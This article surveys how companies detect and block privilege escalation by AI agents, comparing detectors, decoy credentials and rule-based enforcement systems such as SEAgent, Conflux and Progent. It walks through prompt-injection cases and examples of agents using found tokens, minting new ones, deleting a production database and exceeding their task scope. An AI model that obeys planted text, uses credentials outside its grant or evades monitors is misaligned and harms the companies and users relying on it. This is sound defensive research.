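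In the Help Net Security interview *AI agent intent is a starting point, not a security strategy*, Itamar Apelblat, whose company Token Security sells protection for agent identities, describes a support ticket that asks for an administrator's password to be reset. One agent reads the ticket and passes the account number to a second agent, which may reset anyone's password. Neither checks whether the sender has any right to that account. The logs record a trusted agent making a permitted call, but not the ticket or handoff that led to it. Apelblat says security tools miss an identity that performs "allowed actions in the wrong sequence for the wrong reason".

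A detector must also handle gaps in its records. Suppose a rule requires an approval before each payment, and the log contains none for invoice 17. *Intrusion Detection for Agentic Processes* (Brömme, 2026) calls the approval "unobserved" if the approval log was working at the time and "unknown" if it wasn't. Neither state proves that nobody approved the payment. A detector that treated every gap as an escalation would raise an alarm for each payment made during a logging outage. The paper is conceptual and reports no detection tests, but a company can apply this distinction without adopting the rest of its model.

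The records are sensitive because prompts and tool results can contain customer data and passwords. OpenAI advises companies to keep references and decisions where they can, and to collect less of the prompt and tool content.

### Three checks on one log

The simplest detectors compare each call with a list and need no training. Three such checks are:

1. Is this action on this resource in the grant, G?
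2. Did the authorization server issue this credential to this session?
3. Does the call create a token, add a user or change a role?

In the invented log below, the invoice agent's session has received one token, K1. The agent then finds the finance manager's token, K7, in a file.

| Line | Time | Token | Call | Result | Checks that raise an alert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18:04:01 | K1 | Read invoice 17 | Allowed | None |
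| 2 | 18:04:02 | K1 | Release payment 17 | Refused | Grant |
| 3 | 18:04:04 | K7 | Read purchase order 882 | Allowed | Credential |
| 4 | 18:04:06 | K7 | Create token K8 | Allowed | Grant, credential, token creation |
| 5 | 18:04:07 | K8 | Release payment 17 | Allowed | Grant, credential |
| 6 | 18:04:09 | K1 | Propose payment for the subscription renewal | Allowed | None |

The refused call on line 2 adds nothing to E, the set of privileges the agent has exercised, but a detector should still report the attempt. Line 3 passes the grant check because the agent may read purchase orders, so only the credential check detects that it is using someone else's token. The renewal on line 6 passes every check because it is within the grant, even though it is a scope violation.

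The checks work on this log because the gateway attached the agent's session identifier to every line. In the accounting system's own log, lines 3 to 5 would appear under the manager's name, and she releases payments every day.

Out-of-date lists cause false alarms. In a twelve-hour run with ten-minute tokens, the authorization server adds 71 tokens to the session's list, and any token it fails to add raises an alert. The grant check reports legitimate work if someone has widened the agent's task without updating the grant. The third check needs no list of grants, but it also reports administrators who create accounts as part of their job.

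### Paths to further privileges

A company can also look for excess privileges before an agent uses them. It can draw a graph of its agents, files, credentials and resources, with an arrow from one item to another if access to the first gives access to the second. At PocketOS, arrows would lead from the coding agent to a file, from the file to the domain token, and from the token to the production database. C, the set of actions the agent's credentials permit, includes access to everything the agent can reach by following the arrows.

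The graph can reveal privileges that a plain list of permissions does not show. The intruder who took over an AWS account in November 2025 had permission to edit a function that could create keys for an administrator. The graph would show that this permission led to administrator rights. The company can recalculate the paths whenever a permission changes and raise an alert if an agent gains a path to the payroll or the key store.

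Such a graph leaves out any access that the scan behind it missed, such as a forgotten key in an old configuration file. An alert shows only that an agent could use a privilege, so a large company may get thousands of alerts about access that no agent has used. Some of that access is still worth removing. Token Security found that nobody had ever used 65% of the chatbots it examined, although they still held working credentials.

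### Decoy credentials

A decoy credential gives access to nothing real and no task needs it, so any use of it is suspicious. *PHANTOM* (2026) traces the idea from honeytokens, which include fake accounts, files, database records and credentials, to honeywords, which are decoy password hashes stored beside the real ones. A thief who steals and cracks the hashes can't tell which passwords are decoys, and trying one alerts the server.

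An agent may ignore a decoy if it finds something better first. In one experiment in *Optional Traps*, a web service leaked a real key on a debugging page, and there were decoys elsewhere. In both runs, the attacking model took the real key and never touched a decoy. In a later experiment with a smaller model, a decoy key replaced the real one on the debugging page, and the agent used it in 19 of 20 sessions.

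Removing the leaked page protected the data as well as the decoy did. The smaller model exported the protected records in all 20 sessions with the leak in place. It exported nothing in the 20 sessions without the page, or in the 20 where the page contained a decoy. The decoy's only added benefit was detecting the attacker. At PocketOS, replacing the domain token with a decoy would have revealed the agent's search for credentials, but removing the real token from the file would have been enough to prevent the deletion.

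### Baselines, sequences and plans

Other detectors learn an agent's normal behaviour from features such as how often it uses each tool, how long it waits between calls and how much data it sends, then flag large deviations. Sanna (2025), in *Cross-LLM Generalization of Behavioral Backdoor Detection in AI Agent Supply Chains*, used 51 such features. In one of the planted attacks, agents read about 12 files per run on average, compared with 2 in normal runs. *TraceAegis* (2025) instead learns stable patterns of execution from past runs and checks whether new runs follow them.

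Some sequences of calls are suspicious even when each call is normal. *AIRGuard* (2026) keeps a running ledger of an agent's actions and looks for patterns such as reading a secret and then sending data over the network, or adding a hidden recipient and then sending an email. A similar rule could catch an agent that opens a file of credentials and then uses a new token. But the rule needs both events in the same ledger, so it would miss an agent that reads a secret and passes it to another agent to send.

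A language model can read an agent's sequence of steps instead of matching it against fixed patterns. In *TrajAD* (2026), a model periodically checks the steps so far and halts the agent before the next one if it finds an anomaly.

Shavit (2026), in *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation*, uses a model to estimate the grant from the user's request:

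1. Before the agent reads any outside text, a model receives the request and the list of available tools. It writes a plan of the tools the task needs, any arguments the request fixes, and the necessary order.
2. Ordinary code compares every call with the plan.
3. A second model reviews the calls that don't fit. It sees the request, the plan and the earlier calls, but not the text that the tools returned.

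In one of Shavit's examples, a user asks who is invited to a networking event. The event's description contains an instruction to email an outsider, and the agent tries to obey. The plan includes only calendar and contact lookups, so the code blocks the email.

Hiding tool output from the reviewing model keeps most of an attacker's planted text away from it. Brömme points out that this text can otherwise steer the reviewing model in the same way it steers the agent. Some risk remains in Shavit's design because the agent may copy the planted text into tool call arguments, which the reviewing model reads.

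### Uber's detector in tests and in use

The largest deployment with published results is at Uber. *ADR* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that covers more than 7,200 of the company's computers and over 10,000 agent sessions a day. A program on each computer collects the prompts, reasoning and tool calls that coding agents store locally. One model screens every session for warning signs, including role changes and requests for credentials. If it finds any, a second model investigates by consulting the tool's source code, known attack methods and company policies.

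Li and colleagues tested the system on 302 tasks, 42 of them malicious. It caught 28 of the 42 attacks (67%) and raised no false alarms. The three other detectors they tested caught between 19% and 40% of the attacks and raised 30 to 40 false alarms on the 260 harmless tasks.

The system did much worse on permission abuse, the category closest to privilege escalation, where it caught one of five attacks. Five attacks are too few to estimate a rate. The system plausibly missed the other four because the second model can look up what a tool does and what company policy forbids, but has little beyond the user's prompt to determine what the current session is allowed to do.

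In production, 34% of the alerts that reached Uber's analysts identified real problems. Another 17% identified real but harmless activity, mostly by Uber's own security testers, and 49% were false. Many false alerts came from long sessions on large codebases. The real problems were most often exposed credentials, which are far more common than other attacks, so the 34% is weak evidence of how well the system would detect an agent that took over an administrator's role. These percentages also cover only alerts, so they don't measure how many attacks the system missed.

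### Results on new tasks and new models

The following results come from different kinds of data, and the false alarm rates are per task for ADR, per session in Zavrak's *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* (2026), and per call for Shavit.

| Detector | Test data | Caught | False alarms | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, two models | 42 malicious and 260 harmless tasks | 67% | 0% | 18.5 seconds on average, after collection |
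| Zavrak, text of the calls | RAS-Eval, tasks absent from training | 93% | 7% | After the session ends |
| Zavrak, text of the calls | ATBench, about 1,000 short sessions | 61% | 21% | After the session ends |
| Shavit, comparison with a plan | Injected calls in simulated office work | 76% | 5% | Microseconds per call |
| Shavit, behavioural baselines | The same calls | 7–12% | 5% | Scored over recent calls |

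Shavit's 5% false-alert rate would be unusable for a fast agent if it applied to each call. The invoice agent makes 432,000 calls a day, so it would trigger 21,600 false alerts daily.

Zavrak tested whether detectors learn to recognise attacks or only the tasks they have already seen. Detectors were scored by AUROC, the chance that a detector ranks a random attacked session above a random harmless one, so guessing scores 0.5. A detector that saw only tool names and the sizes and fingerprints of the data scored 0.90 when sessions were split at random between training and testing, but 0.64 when all the test tasks were new. With the full text of arguments and responses, the same type of detector fell only from 0.99 to 0.89. A published detection rate from a random split may therefore be a poor guide to how well a detector will work on new tasks.

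Small changes to the arguments an agent sends to a tool were also hard to detect. One of Zavrak's detectors caught 37% of attacks that altered only the arguments, against 87% of those that altered both arguments and responses. A false bank account on an otherwise normal payment is this kind of change. Zavrak also notes that the detector may have partly recognised one language model's writing, because all the RAS-Eval attacks ran on a single model while the harmless sessions came from eight.

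A detector can also become less accurate when the agent's model changes. Sanna collected 1,198 runs from six models and planted attacks in half of the runs. Detectors trained on runs from one model were right 92.7% of the time on that model and 49.2% of the time on the others, which is no better than guessing. Timing was the least stable feature. A detector trained on runs from several models, with the model's identity as an input, was right 90.6% of the time.

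*OpenClawBench* (2026) reports a more encouraging result. Its detector, trained on runs from five models, had an F1 score of 0.767 on runs from a sixth, compared with 0.793 when training included the sixth model. F1 combines the share of alerts that were correct with the share of anomalies caught. The variety of the training data may explain the difference from Sanna's result. However, a language model labelled most of the data, so the score partly measures agreement with that model.

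Both studies suggest that a company should record the model version with every session and retest its detector before upgrading the model. The evidence has a larger gap on new kinds of attack. Zavrak held back tasks from training but not attack types, and Sanna's study excludes any attack type that is absent from the training data.

### Five escalations in 10,000 sessions

Escalations are rare, and this makes even an accurate detector produce mostly false alerts. Let π be the share of sessions with an escalation, d the share of those that the detector catches, and f the share of harmless sessions that it flags. The chance that an alert is real is

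πd / (πd + (1 − π)f).

Suppose a company runs 10,000 agent sessions a day and 5 of them involve an escalation. A detector that catches 95% of escalations and flags 1% of harmless sessions would catch 4.75 of the 5 on average, but also flag about 100 harmless sessions. Only 4.5% of the alerts would be real, and if each took ten minutes to check, analysts would need more than 17 hours a day. For half the alerts to be real, the detector could flag at most one harmless session in about 2,100.

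Zavrak's detectors fall well short of that. At the rates measured on RAS-Eval, the company would get between 4 and 5 real alerts a day and about 710 false ones. At the ATBench rates it would get 3 real alerts and over 2,100 false ones.

Uber's system raised no false alarms on the 260 harmless tasks in its test, but that is too few to show that it would raise none in a day of 10,000 sessions. A detector with a true false alarm rate of 1.1% would have about a 5% chance of passing 260 tasks without a false alarm, and it would produce about 110 false alerts a day.

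Requiring two signals to agree can remove most false alerts. Suppose the first detector flags 1% of harmless sessions. Suppose also that a credential check catches 90% of escalations and flags 2% of harmless sessions, and that its mistakes are independent of the first detector's. Both will then flag only 0.02% of harmless sessions.

| Rule for raising an alert | Real alerts a day | False alerts a day | Escalations missed a day |
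|---|---|---|---|
| First detector only | 4.75 | 100 | 0.25 |
| Either signal | 4.98 | 298 | 0.03 |
| Both signals, independent mistakes | 4.28 | 2 | 0.73 |
| Both signals, half the first detector's mistakes shared | 4.28 | 50 | 0.73 |

If the mistakes are independent, about two thirds of the alerts are real, but the company misses about five escalations a week instead of about two. Uber's two-stage system has the same trade-off. When Li and colleagues sent every session straight to the second model, it caught about 80% of attacks instead of 67%, but raised two false alarms instead of none.

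The benefit shrinks quickly if the signals make the same mistakes, as the last row shows. A long session on a large codebase may confuse two models that read the same transcript. A record from the authorization server and a score based on the agent's behaviour have less in common. Shavit's second model, which reads much of the same material as the plan check, removed only 7 of the 28 remaining false alarms in one configuration. It cleared none of the 226 harmful calls it reviewed.

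### Agents without a routine

One objection to behavioural baselines is that an agent has no routine to base them on. It chooses its own steps and, given a new request, can use tools it has never used before. The invoice agent does the same job every day, but a coding agent may repair a build in the morning and write a report in the afternoon. Shavit's results support the objection, since the baselines caught at most 12% of injected calls.

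Comparing calls with the current task avoids this problem, but the plan for the task may be wrong. At least 15% of the harmless tasks in Shavit's test needed a tool that the plan had left out. In a replay of recorded attacks, the full set of checks cut the attacks' success rate from 45.7% to 3.3%, but it flagged at least one call in 40% of harmless tasks. A lighter version, which ignored the order of calls and let the agent read its user's own data freely, blocked 8.8% of harmless tasks and flagged others for review. With this version, 4.3% of attacks still reached their harmful step.

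The recordings came from a model released in May 2024. The same attack failed in all 20 runs when Shavit tried it on a newer model without any defence. The replay therefore shows how the checks would treat an agent that obeys planted text, but not how often a current agent would obey it.

### Stolen accounts

Another objection is that logs record which agent acted but not the person behind it. Including the clerk's name in tokens and a task identifier on each record largely solves this for legitimate requests, but it doesn't help if someone has taken over the clerk's account. When the impostor asks the agent for the payroll file, the plan includes that file, so every call fits the plan.

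In Shavit's simulations, the plan check did no better than chance when another person took over partway through a session. The best baseline caught 24% of the calls after such a takeover, at a 5% false alarm rate. Shavit suggests comparing requests with the person's standing role instead of the current task, but did not test this. A company could do this by checking each request against the user's privileges, the set U in the trainee's example. An impostor who asked only for things the real user may see would still pass.

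### Alerts that come too late

In the invented log, the first alert comes at 18:04:02 and the agent releases the payment five seconds later. No analyst would have opened the alert by then. Uber's system is slower because it collects data from each computer only once an hour, and the 18.5 seconds of analysis start after that. The invoice agent can make up to 18,000 calls between two collections. Zavrak's detector runs only after the session ends.

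At Uber, an exposed credential had often already left the company by the time an alert reached analysts. Uber therefore added a check that runs before a prompt leaves the developer's machine. It searches for text that looks like a key or password and can block the prompt. Of the 212 credentials it flagged, 206 were real.

The company can also hold a risky call until a slower check finishes. The invoice agent proposes 8,640 payments a day. At 18.5 seconds each, checking a day's proposals one after another would take 44 hours, so the company would have to run checks in parallel or hold only the unusual proposals. Comparing a call with a plan or a list takes microseconds, so the gateway can do it before every call and enforce a rule as well as detect violations.

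Late alerts are still useful when an escalation takes several steps. The agent that skipped the installer's prompt continued for minutes, and an alert on the first forced command could have stopped it before it tried to get administrator rights.

### Automatic responses

An automatic response has to be acceptable even when the alert is wrong. If the company ended every session the first detector flagged, it would halt about 100 harmless ones a day. OpenAI advises companies to automate only containment measures that have narrow effects and that they have approved in advance, and to leave serious or ambiguous incidents to people.

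Brömme recommends recording the strength of the evidence separately from the possible damage. Weak evidence that an agent is about to delete a database may justify delaying the deletion, but not revoking all of the agent's access. A harmless mistake needs only a log entry, even if the evidence for it is strong.

| Alert | Automatic response | Decision for a person |
|---|---|---|
| Call outside the grant | Refuse the call; hold payment proposals after repeated attempts | Whether the grant is too narrow |
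| Credential from outside the session | Refuse it when the agent presents it | Whether to revoke it everywhere |
| New token or changed role | Suspend the new token or role | Whether the change was legitimate |
| New path to sensitive access | Notify the owner | Which permission to remove |
| Use of a decoy | Suspend the agent for 15 minutes | Whether to end the session |
| Unusual behaviour or suspicious sequence | Hold the next irreversible action; record more detail | Whether the agent has gone wrong |

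The 15-minute suspension comes from *Optional Traps*, whose decoy also caught a legitimate agent. When the suspension ends, a legitimate agent can continue without anyone restoring its access. In a separate test on Google's cloud, an attacker logged in to a decoy service while holding a valid token for the real one. The system refused the attacker's next request within 303 milliseconds of the login, while another client completed all 100 of its requests. The test was run only once, and revocation signals between companies would take longer.

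Refusing a found credential only when the agent presents it also avoids disrupting the credential's other users. PocketOS's domain token may have been in use elsewhere, and revoking it could have interrupted that work. In the invented log, the gateway could refuse K7 from the invoice agent after the alert at 18:04:04. If it did so within two seconds, the agent could not create K8 or use it to release the payment, and the manager could still use K7.

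## The case for blocking escalation by fixed rules

In the invented log, the agent released a payment five seconds after the first alert. Supporters of fixed rules want to prevent that payment instead of reporting it. They propose an enforcement point outside the model that checks every action before it takes effect and refuses any action the rules don't allow. A planted instruction may change what the model proposes, but it has no effect on a rule that the model can't edit.

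Advocates of fixed rules also distrust detectors because their results are probabilistic. Christodorescu and colleagues point out that a monitor that correctly denied unauthorised access 99% of the time would still let attackers through the other 1%. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of getting through, an attacker who made 100 attempts would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Attackers can improve their odds by searching systematically for inputs that look harmless. By contrast, a rule that compares a bank account with the vendor records gives the same result every time.

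A filter that sees only what the model sees also can't distinguish a trusted writer from an untrusted one when their text is identical, which Buckley and Schroeder de Witt (2026) prove in *Conflux* with a pair of such cases. Suppose a note gives a new bank account for supplier 208. In one case the finance manager wrote it, and in the other a stranger wrote the same words. A deterministic filter must give the same answer both times, so it either lets the stranger redirect a payment or blocks the manager's genuine change. To tell the two cases apart, it needs a record of who wrote the note.

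They also prove that rules alone can't do the agent's job. If the agent is allowed to propose paying either invoice 17 or invoice 18, its permissions don't show which one the clerk meant. The model has to choose the action within the limits the rules set.

### How an enforcement point decides

Pi, an open-source toolkit for building coding agents, has a suitable place for such a check. *Authority Is Not a String* (2026) uses it to control an agent's calls without changing Pi itself. With the same kind of check, a payment proposal would go like this:

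1. The model proposes a call, which consists of a tool name and arguments: "propose payment", invoice 17, the amount and the bank account.
2. Before running the tool, the runtime passes the call to the enforcement point.
3. The enforcement point compares the tool and its arguments with the rules. It uses the values the tool would receive, not the model's description of them.
4. If a rule depends on provenance, meaning where information came from, the enforcement point looks up what the agent has read and who wrote it.
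5. The enforcement point allows the call, refuses it or asks a person. After a refusal, the runtime cancels the call and sends the model the reason.

Developers may have to add this check themselves. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026), an audit of common agent frameworks, found that the frameworks control which tools an agent can use but by default do not authorise each call. In such a framework, an invoice agent with a payment tool can propose paying a known supplier or a stranger.

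### SEAgent: following information to sensitive tools

SEAgent, which *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* introduced in January 2026, uses mandatory access control, in which central rules bind every agent. The paper defines escalation by what a request needs. Let T be the smallest set of actions that fulfils the user's request. An agent escalates when it performs an action a such that

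a ∉ T.

Actions include tool calls, with their arguments, and messages to other agents. This definition is stricter than one that only checks whether the agent's actions fall within its grant, G. The invoice agent's grant allows it to renew the document-signing subscription, but no invoice requires the renewal, so it counts as an escalation here, as does an unnecessary lookup.

SEAgent can't apply this definition directly because T is often unknown in advance. It looks instead for untrusted information on its way to a sensitive tool. The paper lists five ways an attack can start:

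1. A malicious user gives the agent an instruction.
2. A tool returns text that contains one, such as a supplier's invoice.
3. A database that the agent searches for background contains planted text.
4. One agent sends another an instruction, which makes the second a confused deputy.
5. An untrusted agent from a third party calls a tool itself.

In one demonstration, a user installs a third-party web-browsing agent with hidden instructions to ask the smart-lock agent to unlock the front door before each search. The browsing agent has no access to the lock, but the smart-lock agent does, and it unlocks the door.

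To stop this, SEAgent labels every tool by what it acts on, whether it reads, writes or executes, and how sensitive the operation is. Two more labels show whether the tool's results are trustworthy and whether they contain personal data. Agents and databases get similar labels. While the agents work, SEAgent draws a graph with an arrow for each tool call, result and message. Each rule names a path through the graph, a condition on the labels along it and a response (allow, deny or ask the user).

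The researchers tested four rules:

| Information comes from | It reaches | Response |
|---|---|---|
| An external tool with unfiltered results | A tool that writes or executes, with moderate or high sensitivity | Deny |
| A tool that returns highly sensitive personal data | The email-sending tool | Deny |
| An unfiltered database | Any tool above low sensitivity | Deny |
| An unfiltered agent | Any tool above low sensitivity | Deny |

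The last rule blocks the unlocking because the path may pass through other agents. SEAgent checks the most specific rules first and applies the first match. If no rule matches, it allows the action.

An attacker could also plant an instruction that takes effect on the user's next request. SEAgent clears the agent's context and the graph after each request, but saves earlier requests and tool results with their origins. A language model selects the saved entries needed for the next request, and SEAgent restores their text and their arrows in the graph. The model can only copy entries, so it can't remove an invoice's origin by rewriting the invoice.

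SEAgent stopped every attack in two benchmarks. In AgentDojo, agents do banking, travel, messaging and office tasks while reading planted instructions. Attacks succeeded in 39.1% of cases without protection and in none with SEAgent. In InjecAgent, which covers harmful actions and data theft, attacks succeeded in 7% to 80% of cases without protection, depending on the category, and in none with SEAgent. The researchers had no large benchmark for attacks between agents, so their evidence for those attacks is the front-door demonstration.

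Task completion was measured on another benchmark, API-Bank, as the share of tool calls and arguments that matched the expected answer. Each task was a single request in one version and a conversation the agent had to continue in the other, where SEAgent used its memory.

| Tools per task | Single request: unprotected | Single request: SEAgent | Conversation: unprotected | Conversation: SEAgent |
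|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 75% | 76% | 78% |
| 2 | 79% | 71% | 74% | 50% |
| 3 or more | 63% | 68% | 67% | 78% |

The average across all conversations fell from 73% to 68%, which the paper calls modest. The drop on two-tool tasks was much larger, from 74% to 50%, so a company whose agent mostly combines two tools should test for it.

Checking the rules added only 3 to 6 milliseconds on average in two multi-agent scenarios, although the researchers had switched off enforcement there. The memory adds more overhead in short conversations. On one-tool tasks, it raised the average time from 1.8 to 5.8 seconds and used 35% more tokens, the units of text a model processes. In the longer multi-agent conversations, SEAgent used 32% to 39% fewer tokens because it left out old material.

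Achieving the same zero attack rate with the invoice agent would be difficult without blocking legitimate work. If the company labels suppliers' invoices as external and unfiltered, and payment proposals as highly sensitive, the first rule blocks every proposal the agent makes after reading an invoice. Labelling the invoices as trusted would let the agent work but also let a false footer through. The company would need someone to write a narrower rule, such as one that denies a proposal only if the bank account differs from the vendor record. SEAgent supports such rules about arguments.

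### Conflux: checking everyone who influenced an action

Conflux takes its permissions from a company's existing access-control system and applies them to every principal whose information influenced an action. A principal is a person or agent that can write information, and a document's influence counts as its author's.

Let D be the set of principals whose information reached the action or its important arguments, and let P(u) be the set of actions that principal u may currently perform. Conflux allows an action a only if it knows every member of D, D isn't empty, and

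a ∈ P(u) for every u in D.

Buckley and Schroeder de Witt call an action an escalation if any principal who influenced it lacks permission for it. The agent's authority is therefore limited to the permissions that all of those principals share. Reading another document can reduce that authority but never increase it.

Suppose invoice 17 has a footer that gives false bank details:

1. The clerk asks the agent to process the invoice. D contains only her, and she may propose payments.
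2. The agent reads the purchase order and the vendor record, both written by the finance manager. D now contains the clerk and the manager, who may also propose payments.
3. The agent reads invoice 17. The supplier joins D.
4. The model proposes a payment to the account in the footer. The supplier has no permission to propose payments, so Conflux refuses and names the rule that caused the refusal.

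Conflux doesn't need to detect whether the footer is an attack. But a legitimate invoice also adds the supplier to D, so Conflux would block that payment too. The company could fix this by giving the supplier a limited permission, because Conflux can also check each principal against the important arguments of a call.

| What the supplier may prompt | Honest invoice 17 | Invoice 17 with a false account |
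|---|---|---|
| No payment proposals | Refused | Refused |
| Any payment proposal | Proposed | Proposed to the false account |
| A proposal to its account in the vendor record | Proposed | Refused |

The third option works, but it requires the company to write a rule for invoices, which it had hoped to avoid by reusing its access-control system. If a supplier really changes its bank, an employee has to update the vendor record first.

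Sometimes reordering the work is enough. If the agent has to send an internal report and summarise an outsider's document, it can send the report first, while D contains only employees. Or it can read the document in a separate branch whose contents never reach the report. Buckley and Schroeder de Witt call this exposure planning. It doesn't help when a single action needs information from someone who isn't allowed to perform it, as most invoice payments do.

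After approving an action, Conflux issues a certificate tied to that action, the set D and the current version of the rules. It checks the certificate just before the action takes effect. If an administrator has withdrawn the clerk's permission in the meantime, Conflux refuses the action.

Buckley and Schroeder de Witt prove that the rule prevents escalation under five assumptions: every action passes through the check, the software applies the rule correctly, there is no gap between the final check and the action, D is known and not empty, and the record of influence is accurate. They consider the last assumption the most open to dispute. If the clerk copies a supplier's text into a new note and the system records her as the only author, D omits the supplier. An attacker who controls a mail gateway could also deliver a genuine message and withhold its correction. The record would then include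 the writer of the message but not the attacker who decided what the agent saw.

There is no evidence yet from agents at work. Conflux's runs on AgentDojo involved only reading, so they don't show how many attacks it stops or how many tasks an agent completes under it. The paper gives no overhead figures either. Its closest evidence is a test that applied three ways of recording influence to 351 constructed cases, without using a language model. Of these cases, 208 were tasks that an agent could complete securely and 48 were open to attack.

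| Who counts as an influence | Secure tasks allowed | Secure tasks refused | Vulnerable cases allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the person making the request | 208 | 0 | 48 of 48 |
| Everyone who may have written the information | 173 | 35 | 0 of 48 |
| Everyone who did contribute | 208 | 0 | 0 of 48 |

With the cautious record, the rule blocked 17% of the secure tasks because the record listed 8.6 principals on average when only about three had contributed. A company considering Conflux should therefore first check how accurately its mail, files and databases record their authors.

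### Where CaMeL, Progent and MiniScope get their permissions

In CaMeL, one model turns the user's request into a program before reading any outside text, and a second model, which can't choose tools, processes that text. An interpreter runs the program, tracks where each value came from and checks each tool call against developers' policies. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) notes that the programs use a restricted form of Python, and that some of its features make it hard to guarantee in advance where information will flow.

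An attacker can still change the values in a program that was fixed in advance. SEAgent tested CaMeL with a homeowner who asks an agent to give her daughter access to the house, using an ID from a recent message. An attacker had inserted text with a different ID into the message, so the agent followed the correct steps but gave the attacker access. A policy on who may supply the ID could have prevented this, but a developer would have had to write it.

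Progent has a language model write the permissions for each task. Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, describe how it keeps that model from silently widening them:

1. The model reads the user's request and writes rules for the tools and arguments it requires. It hasn't yet read anything an attacker could have written.
2. Progent blocks any call that no rule allows.
3. When new information arrives, the model may propose new rules. A solver, a program that settles logical questions, checks whether the new rules permit any call that the old ones did not.
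4. If they don't, Progent applies them automatically. If they do, somebody has to approve the change.

If the invoice agent gets a supplier's account from the vendor record, the model can narrow the payment rule to that account. If text in a footer then led the model to add a second account, that change would need approval. On AgentDojo, only 6% of updates needed approval. Progent cut the attack success rate from 39.9% to 1.0% even when the approver accepted everything, and to zero when a person reviewed the rules. The agent completed about as many tasks as before.

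*MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) derives permissions from OAuth scopes. It groups tools by the scopes that cover them and treats a scope that covers more tools as broader. For each plan the agent submits, an optimisation program calculates the smallest set of permissions that covers the plan, and the user approves any that are missing. MiniScope added 1% to 6% to response times. In a simulation of three months of Gmail use, it prompted users for confirmation at a rate of 18% to 60%, depending on the type of user.

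The smallest set of permissions for one plan may still be more than the task needs. Zhou and Zhang compare a plan that processes records locally with one that sends a larger dataset to an outside service. The second plan may need every permission it gets, although the first would do the job with fewer. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) questions whether a single minimum always exists. To find a supplier's address, for example, an agent could read either the mailbox or the contact list, and neither permission includes the other. MiniScope chooses between such permissions by assigning each a cost.

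### Escalation without an attacker

The PocketOS deletion contradicts the SEAgent paper's assumption that agents escalate only when an attacker's input prompts them. SEAgent allows any action that no rule matches, and none of its four test rules would have matched the deletion. Conflux would also have allowed it if the developer had permission to delete production data, because nobody else had influenced the action.

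Defenders of fixed rules can reply that a rule can block an action regardless of why the agent takes it. SEAgent could have a rule that denies deletion of any production volume, and Progent blocks every call that its rules for the task don't allow. This reply is sound for calls that pass through the enforcement point. It also means that a company worried about overstepping agents needs to limit actions as well as outside influence. If a system allows every action that no rule forbids, it stops only the mistakes that its rule writers anticipated.

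An agent can still overstep without breaking the rules. Progent might block the subscription renewal, since its rules come from the clerk's request to match invoices, but a rule that allows payments to any approved vendor would let the renewal through. By design, MiniScope doesn't prevent misuse within an approved scope either.

### Who writes the rules

Each system replaces some of the manual work with something else a company has to get right:

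| System | Main source of permissions | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| SEAgent | Labels and central rules | Someone labels a dangerous tool as harmless |
| Conflux | Existing access-control system | Old permissions are too broad |
| CaMeL | User's request and developers' policies | A policy misses an important argument |
| Progent | A model's reading of the task | The first rules are too broad |
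| MiniScope | OAuth scopes that cover the plan | The scope allows more than the task |

*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) objects that Progent's guarantees depend on correct and complete hand-written policies, and that text planted in a tool's result might loosen the rules during an update. Progent's solver addresses the second problem if the approver reads the requests, but it can't show that the original rules were right. In Shi and colleagues' tests on another benchmark, the remaining attacks mostly used tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of the tools the task needed. The researchers doubt that a person could have told them apart without knowing which tools to trust.

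Rules written by a model may still be good enough for routine work. Progent's initial rules, without updates, reduced the attack success rate on AgentDojo to 2.5%. An administrator can add fixed prohibitions that the model's rules can't override, so the company only has to write the few most important rules by hand, such as who may release a payment.

### Blocking useful work

Surapani and colleagues want researchers to report false refusals, the burden on users and delays alongside the attacks prevented, since a system that refused every action would have a perfect security record. SEAgent's security results are incomplete by that standard because its task-completion figures come from different tasks than those used to test security.

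On API-Bank, SEAgent wrongly stopped two tasks, about 5% of those using three or more tools. In both, an agent read Wikipedia and then tried to record health data or book an appointment. The researchers suggest labelling Wikipedia as trusted. That would fix the two tasks, but because anyone can edit Wikipedia, it would also again allow attacks through instructions planted there. A rule that lets the agent book appointments but checks the recipient and date would be safer.

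Defenders also argue that a refusal need not end a task. When Progent blocks a call, it gives the agent the reason and prompts it to continue by other means, which the agent can often do. Conflux's exposure planning may avoid the refusal. Neither approach works when a payment depends on an unapproved bank account, but in that case it seems reasonable to delay the payment until somebody checks with the supplier.

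### Actions that bypass the check

Rules protect only the paths on which the company enforces them. One version of Progent sits between an agent and its outside tools, but it can't control tools built into the agent. Another version, which developers add to the agent's own code, can control those built-in tools. Both versions cover only tool calls, so they can't stop planted text from making an agent give its user a false answer.

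The SEAgent paper reports such a gap in IsolateGPT, a system that isolates an agent's tools from one another. IsolateGPT blocked nearly every attack that arrived through a tool, but it did not isolate the model that planned the work. Text from a poisoned database could reach that model, and 43% to 55% of those attacks succeeded.

Some tools are also hard to write rules for. A file-reading tool receives a path, which the enforcement point can compare with a list. A command tool receives free text that might read a file, contact a hosting company or do both. If the rules allow every command, an agent that finds a token can use it to call a service directly. Browser agents have a similar problem because a click at a given point on the screen could do anything. Christodorescu and colleagues describe ceLLMate, which instead checks the requests that the browser sends to websites, because a purchase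 request looks different from a search request.

The defenders answer that the check should go where the agent can't avoid it. MiniScope keeps the user's credentials out of the agent's reach and adds them only to calls it has approved. A company can also block the agent's machine from contacting any service except through the gateway, as in SoundGate's stricter setup. The agent may then still find a token in a file, but it can't send the token to any service unless the gateway allows the call.

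### Refusals as a detection signal

An enforcement point also produces alerts when it refuses calls. A refused call has broken a known rule, whereas a behavioural baseline only estimates how unusual a call is. If the rule exactly matches the agent's granted permissions, every refused call is a real attempt to exceed them.

SEAgent's results support using refusals this way. On InjecAgent, its rules fired about as often as attacks succeeded against the unprotected agent. In database attacks aimed at physical harm, for example, the rules fired in 79% of cases, while the attacks succeeded in 80% of cases without protection. The refusals seem to have occurred when the model obeyed the attacker, not whenever it read planted text.

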